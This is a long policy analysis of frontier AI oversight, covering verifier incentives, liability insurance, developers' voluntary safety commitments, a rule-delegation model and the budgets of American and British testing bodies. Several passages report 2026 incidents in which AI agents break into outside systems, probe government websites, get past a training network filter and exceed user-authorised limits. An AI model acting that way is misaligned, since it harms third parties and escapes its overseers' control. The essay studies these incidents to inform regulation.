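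Suppose a verifier's business is worth $100 million, and one developer accounts for $40 million of that. If a damning report has a 50% chance of driving the developer away, honesty costs the verifier $20 million on average. If the verifier has a 2% chance of losing its licence over a lenient report, leniency costs it $2 million on average. A verifier that cares mainly about money will be lenient.

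The bill does include some protections. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest, and congressional auditors would report each year on whether verifiers were independent. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make, so verifiers would have a good reason to put problems in writing.

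But victims of a catastrophe generally couldn't sue the verifier unless they could prove that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. Some immunity may be necessary, because one lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster could bankrupt a testing company, and few would take the work at that risk. Immunity still leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for carelessness, and that penalty depends on someone discovering the mistake.

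### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a randomised trial of an alternative in which factories did not choose their own auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

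The trial covered 473 factories and lasted two years. The researchers randomly selected 233 factories for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers measured a random sample of the same factories again to check the auditors' readings.
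- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the engineers' measurements showed that about 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited then cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

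This is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives and factories respond to honest audits. It doesn't show that random assignment alone would have been enough, because the researchers changed several things together. The example of the $100 million verifier suggests that either assignment or checking could help. If the government assigned verifiers, a damning report would no longer lose them business. If officials repeated enough tests to catch a lenient verifier a quarter of the time, leniency would cost $25 million on average, more than the $20 million cost of honesty.

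Checking verifiers' results would be much harder for AI than it was in Gujarat. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions and get a reading on the same scale. But two competent verifiers might give a model different tools and time limits, and reach different scores without either cheating. The government would have to repeat the original test exactly to catch a false result, and would need its own experts to catch a badly designed test.

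### Random assignment and pooled fees

Lawmakers could copy the first two changes made in Gujarat fairly easily. Every very large developer would pay into a fund, and an agency would assign each developer a verifier and pay the verifier from that fund. A developer then couldn't punish a verifier for a harsh report by replacing it or withholding its pay.

This would sacrifice some of the competition that Hadfield wants. If an agency assigns the work and sets the price, a verifier gains little by inventing a faster test. It may do as little work as possible, because its fee is the same either way. A randomly chosen verifier might also know nothing about a particular developer's systems, and changing verifiers frequently would give more people access to valuable secrets.

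Anthropic's proposal to assign evaluators at random from among those with high ratings would preserve some competition. Verifiers would compete for good ratings from the agency instead of for developers' approval. Assignments could last several years so that verifiers have time to learn a developer's systems. But the agency would have to give high ratings for finding real problems, and it would need enough expertise to recognise them.

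### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that relied on a lenient test would have to pay if the model then caused damage, so it would have a financial reason to assess the model well. The insurer would in effect write part of the safety standard, because it could charge more for a risky model, insist on certain safeguards or refuse to cover the model.

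Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains when the benefits of insurance are likely to outweigh moral hazard. Insurers have the most room to improve a company's behavior when the company couldn't pay for the harm itself, when being cautious puts it at a competitive disadvantage, or when its managers are overconfident. Trout finds all three problems in frontier AI, especially for catastrophes. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, though the company didn't fund the paper.

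The developer in the earlier example gains $50 million by releasing early, at a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing the $20 billion it is worth. Suppose the law makes it buy $10 billion of insurance and the insurer raises its premium to match the extra risk. The expected cost of releasing early rises from $20 million to $30 million, which is still less than the $50 million gain. Waiting would be more profitable only if the required cover exceeded $30 billion.

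Insurance on that scale is hard to find. American nuclear plants offer a partial precedent. Each site must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and if damages exceed that, every operator contributes to a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who paid for any damage beyond that.

An insurer can price frequent losses well because it has records of past claims. If a thousand companies use similar models for customer service, their insurer will soon know how often mistakes lead to lawsuits. Catastrophes are too rare to provide such a record. If six developers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one each year, catastrophes will occur about 170 years apart on average. An insurer that put each developer's chance at one in ten thousand could charge a tenth of the correct premium for decades without discovering its mistake.

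An insurer might also charge too little on purpose to win customers, as insurers in other markets have done. Trout therefore wouldn't rely on ordinary competition. He favours one specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Developers in a mutual would pay for one another's disasters, so each would want the others inspected. The mutual would resemble an industry body whose members have money at stake. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the insurance requirement through an insurer they wholly own, because they would then still be paying for their own accidents.

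Insurers also care only about harm they have to pay for. If victims can't trace a cyberattack to a particular model, or a court finds that the developer wasn't negligent, the insurer loses nothing. Trout therefore thinks compulsory insurance works best alongside a rule that makes a developer pay even when nobody can prove it was careless. Such a rule would remove arguments about negligence but wouldn't help a victim who couldn't identify the model.

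### The 46 percent model with a verifier and an insurer

The hypothetical developer's model passed the company's own test with a score of 46 percent but would have scored 64 percent with more time. If the company's revenue over the past three years totaled $3.5 billion, it would be below the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion threshold and wouldn't need a verifier. The company had followed its framework, and its annual auditor would check only that.

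Now suppose the company is large enough to need a verifier. A good verifier might repeat the test with more time, report the problem on 1 November and recommend limiting the hacking functions to vetted customers. The company would have until 15 November to reply, and the verifier would then have a week to judge its response. Unless the Under Secretary's regulations made the correction mandatory, the company could release the model in the meantime, and only an emergency order would clearly stop it.

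The company might also have hired a different verifier, whose approved methods used the shorter time limit. Or the verifier might have noticed the 64 percent score and still judged the model acceptable, reasoning that its value to network defenders outweighed the danger from attackers.

Compulsory insurance would give the company a financial reason to act before release. Suppose an insurer charged $30 million to cover the model as it was, but $12 million if only vetted customers could use the hacking functions. The company would accept the restriction as long as it cost less than $18 million in lost sales. But if victims could trace only one attack in ten to the model, the insurer's discount would reflect only about a tenth of the harm the restriction prevented.

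## Whether developers keep to the standards they write themselves

A developer that writes its own safety standard can fail to keep to it in three ways. The hypothetical company in the earlier sections promised to hold back any model that completed half of its simulated break-ins. It could break that rule by releasing a model that scored 53 percent. It could raise the threshold to 60 percent before releasing the model. Or it could have originally promised to hold back models with "significant" hacking ability, in which case no score would clearly break the rule.

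It is easy to punish a company for breaking its safety framework, but not for changing it or writing it vaguely, because California's SB 53 allows changes and doesn't require precise thresholds. The penalty may even encourage vagueness, since a state will struggle to fine a company for breaking a vague promise.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous abilities (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could do.

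*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal model weights. Two researchers independently answered all 30 for each of the 16 companies, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

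The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 questions, and Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but that can't be right. No company scored above 66.7 percent, so with eleven zeros the average can't exceed 21.)

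These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. The companies had not promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero on security. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but eight of them made no models that produce either. Every company also reported its models' capabilities, which it would probably have done anyway to sell them.

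Some of the promises were too vague to break, such as the companies' commitment "generally" to advance privacy and protect children. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence of success, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't specify such evidence or call for progress reports.

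### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The other eight, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), had not kept this simple, checkable promise. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had no published framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

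The leading American developers all kept this promise, but a published framework can still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each section, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

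Overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, so low scores were likely. But a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion from the twelve companies would have scored 54 percent, so most developers could have tripled their scores by adopting what other companies had already written.

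The frameworks did best at explaining who decides whether to release a model and on what basis, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 percent. Every developer scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, usually because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

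A high score for a written framework doesn't guarantee good conduct. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on its testing, although it had promised to share evaluation results. A company could also score well for a clear threshold that it had set far too high. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 percent.

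The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and broader. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which include safety research, whistleblower protection and military work as well as frameworks. For the frameworks, they used SaferAI's list of indicators but gave their own grades. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results. The institute admits it can't verify what companies say about themselves. It also campaigns for stricter regulation, although it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest and left the grading to them.

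The table compares results for companies that appear in at least two of the studies. A dash means the study didn't cover that company.

| Company | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- | C+ |
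| Google | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | D | F |

Several companies appear in only one study each. IBM scored 53 percent on the White House promises, Salesforce scored 50 percent, and Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37 percent. Magic's framework scored 11 percent and Naver's scored 10 percent. In 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got an overall grade of D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral got failing grades.

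OpenAI and Anthropic rank highest in every study, so the studies probably measure something real. Both companies score about 80 percent when researchers ask whether they have roughly kept their promises, but about a third when researchers ask whether those promises are specific and complete. The public evidence therefore suggests that the main weakness of the leading developers' standards is vagueness, though outsiders would rarely see a secret violation.

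### Thresholds that moved

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 with specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. In August it published the final framework, and the thresholds had gone. A draft binds nobody, so xAI hadn't broken a rule. But the final version also replaced several firm commitments with optional ones. In February xAI had undertaken to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, whereas in August it wrote only that "we may notify" them.

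Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds vaguer. Version 2.0 of its framework covered AI that could greatly accelerate AI research, for instance to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 compares the acceleration with "historical rates" and gives no number. It also allows the company to consider how much a model adds to the risk that competitors' models already pose.

Holding back a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already on sale, but comparing risks with competitors' models lets small increases add up. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 10 percent over what was already available, the last would leave it about 2.6 times as high as at the start, even though each developer could truthfully say that it had made little difference. Meta and OpenAI have also made some of their rules depend on what competitors do.

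Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may change a rule because it has learned that the old one was badly designed. They object that xAI and Google DeepMind didn't clearly explain their changes, so outsiders can't tell whether these companies learned something or just wanted more freedom.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic did explain the most important change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first major safety framework, consisted of conditional promises. For instance, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put matching safeguards in place. Anthropic originally wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous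 AI development*.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this system with version 3.0. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet. The table compares the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with that of Anthropic's announcement of the new version (2026).

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
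|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic promises | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Safeguards "that we plan to pursue regardless of what others do" |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | A condition for going ahead | Partly an "ambitious capabilities-to-mitigations map" for the whole industry |
| Plans for future safety work | Stricter levels that Anthropic would define later | "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" |

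Anthropic gave three reasons:

1. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
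2. Federal politics had turned against safety regulation. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together, and this largely didn't happen.
3. It might be impossible for one company to meet the highest requirements. The research institute RAND had described a level of security that would stop the world's most capable government hackers, and concluded that it was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

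Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily comply, but it chose to admit the problem instead. The new policy also adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, although no Anthropic model required that review in February.

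In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic some credit for dropping a commitment openly, which he argues is better than breaking it silently later. But he also says Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable.

In a personal essay published on the same day as the new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee wrote that he or she expected some people to be upset. The essay pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Version 2.2 did say that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. But one reader commented on the essay that Anthropic employees had told him more than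 a dozen times that the policy was binding. People who trusted the company because of those conversations have a fair complaint, even if the written policy was accurate.

The old policy did affect what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company activated the safeguards for its third safety level, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It says the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards and that they came at a reasonable cost. Before it reached the higher levels, where keeping its promise to pause might have been extremely expensive, Anthropic gave up that promise. This is consistent with developers keeping their rules only while doing so is not too expensive. An honest company that discovered it had promised the impossible might have done the same, but the public would be equally unprotected.

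Dropping the pledge probably had no legal consequences, because Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet requirements such as California's. A law that penalizes a company for breaking its compliance document does not cover stronger promises the company makes elsewhere.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have since supported the idea of a pause, but only if many companies in several countries stop together under rules that everyone can verify. Their proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

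### What made developers hold back in 2026

Developers nevertheless stopped work several times in 2026, sometimes at considerable cost. It is hard to tell how much their own rules influenced those decisions.

The best evidence that developers follow their own written rules comes from August. OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so the company seems to have followed its rule even though doing so was inconvenient.

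But the announcement came three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and then paused part of its training for two weeks. It could hardly have dealt with the matter quietly, because Hugging Face had already made the break-in public.

The law might not have forced OpenAI to report the break-in. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can also count, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Stealing data from a website may not meet either condition. OpenAI also had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body, according to its response to a Future of Life Institute survey earlier in the year.

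Anthropic's case is similar. On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, it revealed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic later halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It had given up its general promise to pause five months earlier, so it wasn't acting on that pledge. The episode shows that a developer can stop risky work voluntarily, but outsiders can't count on it to do so.

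In September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then suspended most other training and testing that involved tool use by its most capable models. Its staff had noticed the problem, which speaks well of its monitoring. But the company was already under strong public and political pressure. A Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was open, and OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had probed government websites, according to the Associated Press.

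The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the most favourable evidence for developers. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but internal tests found that it didn't reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised. OpenAI gave up the release for safety reasons even though no law required it to and the public learned about the problem only because of the report.

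OpenAI's framework may not have required this either, because exceeding a user's instructions is a different kind of problem from the three dangers covered in the April 2025 version. OpenAI's managers therefore probably relied on their own judgement, under scrutiny after a summer of accidents. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December. OpenAI may have fixed the problem or decided to tolerate more of it. A published rule about how often a model may exceed its authority would have let outsiders tell which.

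Outside pressure also helps turn promises into action. The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to have independent external auditors, but the accord gave no date. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

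Frontier developers have a short record, so older industries provide better evidence about whether companies follow voluntary standards over many years. The best-measured case is Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989 to win back public trust after poisonous gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 and killed thousands of people.

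Every member had to take part. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) explains that a member must assess its accident risks, write an emergency plan, train its staff and tell its neighbours about the dangers, but doesn't have to adopt any particular technology or reach a particular level of safety. A frontier developer's safety framework works in much the same way.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, made plants cleaner. They compared toxic releases from members' plants with those from other chemical plants, adjusting for size and line of business. Members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions because some companies will take advantage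 of it.

In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004), Lenox discusses three reasons why such schemes struggle:

- Adverse selection. A company with a bad record gains the most from a badge of good behaviour, so a voluntary scheme may attract the wrong members.
- Moral hazard. Outsiders can't see how hard a company tries once it has the badge, so it can do less than it promised.
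- Free riding. A better reputation helps the whole industry, including companies that did nothing to earn it.

Adverse selection seems to be a minor problem in frontier AI, because the companies with the best safety scores were among the first to sign commitments. Moral hazard is more serious, because outsiders can't see most of what a developer does to test a model. There is also a free-rider problem, since xAI benefits too if Anthropic spends heavily on safety and the public comes to trust AI more.

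The chemical industry as a whole did become cleaner over those years. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The industry's defenders told the newspaper that it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King believes that his research with Lenox helped improve Responsible Care.

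In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King describes what successful schemes share. They rely on campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. They evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties. They also give members forums to negotiate new rules. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, had most of these advantages, including a federal regulator that could shut a plant. But King warns in *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, also from Tuck, that researchers still don't know enough about how such schemes survive.

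Voluntary standards seem to hold better when companies believe that compulsory ones may follow, and frontier AI fits this pattern fairly well. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it cited Washington's hostility to regulation as one reason. By December, three serious bills would have let the government block dangerous models, and developers were hiring auditors to meet a White House deadline.

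King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law had required factories to report their toxic releases since 1987. Without those figures, researchers would have had to judge chemical companies by their published policies, as they mostly have to judge AI developers today. The incident reports and risk summaries that SB 53 requires go to state officials, so outsiders still can't compare how often each developer's models escape from a test.

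## Whether a government can know enough to write good rules

Under SB 53, California officials receive incident reports and risk summaries that the public doesn't see, but developers still know far more than the officials do. Whether this gap should stop officials from writing the rules depends on how far developers' interests differ from the public's, and on how difficult or expensive it would be for officials to get the information themselves.

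### What each side knows

The people who train a model know what data went into it, which abilities surprised them, and which safeguards they tried and dropped because they didn't work. They also use models that nobody outside the company has seen. In the running example, only the testers knew that their model would score 64 percent with more time.

Governments have some knowledge that developers lack. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, lists government resources "that no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence, secure computing environments, and expertise in defending against cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An intelligence agency might know, for instance, that a hostile group has the materials for a weapon but keeps failing at one step. A developer without that information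 can't tell that its model's answer about that step matters more than a hundred others. The developer may also be unable to check whether the answer is right, because the correct method is secret.

Some safeguards need knowledge from both governments and developers. In August 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, announced that they had jointly built a filter to separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. The work combined the agency's knowledge of which questions were dangerous with Anthropic's knowledge of how to build the filter.

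There are also things that neither governments nor developers know. In *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, says that any new AI regulator would have to "build the ruler and use it both at the same time". By contrast, she says, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began its work when randomised trials were more or less settled.

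A regulator can start work before the science is ready. The FDA dates from 1906, but the best-known early randomised drug trial dates from 1948, and Congress did not require drug makers to prove that their products worked until 1962. The FDA's early tests did miss a lot, however.

### A model of who should write the rule

Economists have studied a general version of this problem for decades. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) worked out how much an expert will reveal to a decision-maker who wants something different. Wouter Dessein (2002) asked when the decision-maker should let the expert decide. Bengt Holmström and others have studied which limits the decision-maker should put on the expert's choice, a problem known as optimal delegation.

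Suppose the right strictness for a rule is a number between 0 and 1, where 0 is the laxest rule that could turn out to be right and 1 is the strictest. Every value is equally likely, and only the developer knows which one is right. The public's loss is the square of the gap between the actual rule and the right one, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The developer wants a rule laxer than the right one by a fixed amount, *b*.

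If officials write the rule without any information, they should choose 0.5. Their average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

They could ask the developer first. But if officials simply believed the number they heard, the developer would report one that was too low. Officials would expect this and add something back, so the developer would report an even lower number. No precise report survives this, but a vague one can. When *b* is 0.05, the developer can credibly tell officials which of three ranges contains the right answer:

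| Range the developer reports | Rule that officials write |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

A developer at the border between the first two ranges, where the right strictness is 0.53, would like a rule of 0.48. This is halfway between the rules of 0.27 and 0.70, so the developer gains nothing by lying. The ranges are narrower at the strict end because officials can more readily believe a developer that asks for a strict rule, since it is speaking against its own interest.

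In general, the number of ranges, *N*, is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The average loss is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

With *b* at 0.05, this comes to about 0.016. With *b* at 0.3, *N* is 1, which means officials learn nothing. Too many developers that needed a strict rule would claim to need a lax one, so officials would ignore these claims and choose 0.5.

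If the developer writes the rule, it uses everything it knows, but the rule is always too lax by *b*. The loss is *b*², which is 0.0025 for the small gap and 0.090 for the large one.

The loss is lower when officials set a floor and the developer chooses any rule at or above it than when either one writes the rule alone. The best floor equals *b*, which gives a loss of *b*² − 4*b*³/3 (for *b* up to 0.5). For example, if the gap *b* is 0.3, the best floor is also 0.3. If the right strictness is 0.2, the developer would have chosen −0.1, but the floor raises the rule to 0.3 and cuts the error from 0.3 to 0.1. If the right strictness is 0.9, the developer chooses 0.6 with or without the floor.

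| Who writes the rule | Average loss, *b* = 0.05 | Average loss, *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials, with no information | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Officials, after hearing the developer | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| Developer | 0.0025 | 0.090 |
| Developer, above an official floor | 0.0023 | 0.054 |

When the government's and the developer's interests are close, consulting the developer wastes most of what it knows, and letting it write the rule instead is more than six times better. Uninformed officials do better than an informed developer only when *b*, the gap between their interests, exceeds about 0.29. This result favours developers more than most campaigners for government standards would expect.

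The floor is the best of the four options in both columns, but a floor higher than 2*b* does more harm than having none. If *b* is 0.3, officials can set the floor anywhere up to 0.6 and still improve on what the developer would do alone, but if *b* is 0.05, any floor above 0.1 makes things worse.

### What official knowledge is worth

Officials could also fund their own testing. Suppose their testers can tell only whether the right strictness is in the upper or lower half of the scale. Officials would then set the rule at 0.75 or 0.25, and the average loss would be 0.021 without any help from the developer.

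If officials write the rule with that crude knowledge, the result is much better than the floor's 0.054 for the large gap, but much worse than letting the developer write the rule for the small gap. To match the floor's 0.0023, officials working alone would have to know which of six equal ranges contains the right answer.

Suppose that a loss of 0.01 costs society $100 million a year. When *b* is 0.3, knowing the correct half saves about $330 million a year compared with the best floor. When *b* is 0.05, even perfect knowledge would save only $23 million. A testing agency that cost $100 million a year would therefore be worth funding only in the first case.

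Nobody has measured *b* for frontier AI, and it probably differs between decisions. A developer wants accurate tests for its own use, so the gap may often be small for testing methods, except when an accurate result would delay a release. The gap is likely to be large for decisions about how much danger strangers should bear. In the earlier example, a developer that bore 20 percent of the harm chose a safety level of 0.1 when 0.5 was best for society, a gap of 0.4.

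The results also rest on assumptions that may not hold:

- The developer knows the right answer. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that its own tests couldn't show whether its models had crossed a threshold. An expert who doesn't know the answer has less to contribute, and the case for letting it decide gets weaker.
- Too strict is as bad as too lax. If a lax rule could lead to a catastrophe, officials should set the floor higher than the model suggests.
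- Officials keep their promise not to interfere. Once the developer has chosen 0.6, officials who know *b* can work out that the right rule is 0.9 and change it. A developer that expects this will choose differently and hide what it knows.
- Officials can't check what the developer tells them. In reality they can demand test records and punish lies, which makes asking more useful than it is in the model.

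### What the American and British testing bodies can do

The United States spends very little on this kind of knowledge. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates, $10 million would pay for ten engineers and nothing else. Representative Obernolte's bill would provide $20 million a year, but he thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million.

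UK AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. That is about eight times the budget of CAISI, its US counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, and almost six times according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The second ratio is lower because Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan to CAISI's funds, for a total of about $15 million. Both ratios put the British budget at between $80 million and $90 million.

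That gap is likely to widen. The British government announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same Budget set aside £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security Magazine's *Budget comments* (2026).

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
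|---|---|---|
| Annual funds | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | About £66 million, before the extra £120 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Access to unreleased models | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement |
| Published evaluations | None since June 2026 | Regular |
| Vulnerabilities credited to it in developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos and Fable | None | Several |
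| Power to block a release | None | None |

The two rows before the last come from Transformer, which found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on its Mythos and Fable models both described weaknesses that UK AISI had discovered. Those findings are useful because the developers' own testers had already been working on the models. The lack of published findings from CAISI is weaker evidence, because CAISI may have given the companies findings that they chose not to publish or couldn't publish for security reasons.

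CAISI also has some excellent staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on alignment at OpenAI. But it has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. (The administration has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

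The end of publication in June matters for the quality of the testing body's work as well as for the public, because outside researchers can find mistakes in published methods.

The case for an industry body left open whether good testers would work for much less than $1 million a year, and Britain's experience suggests that some will. Most of the AI Security Institute's job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000. At one senior level, it pays a base salary of £68,770 and adds a "technical talent allowance" that nearly doubles it. Even the top of the range is less than a quarter of Thomas's figure, yet people on these salaries found flaws in models from two of the richest developers in the world. So a government can hire capable testers if it is willing to pay more than its usual scales allow. It may not be able to hire the best ones or keep them for long. Michael Kratsios, the White House's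 science and technology director, told Congress that he wants experts to come for "tours of duty", which suggests he doesn't expect them to stay.

An official body that tests every developer's models can also learn things that no single company is well placed to see. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with those of closed ones. Two recent open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Someone setting a cyber threshold needs to know this gap because it shows roughly how long restricting closed models will keep an ability from attackers.

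The institute still relies on developers' goodwill for access. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found the institute had been unable to access some developers' models before release. Access has improved since then, and Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling Parliament in March 2026 that the institute's tests had found many vulnerabilities. But a developer can still decide which version to share and for how long.

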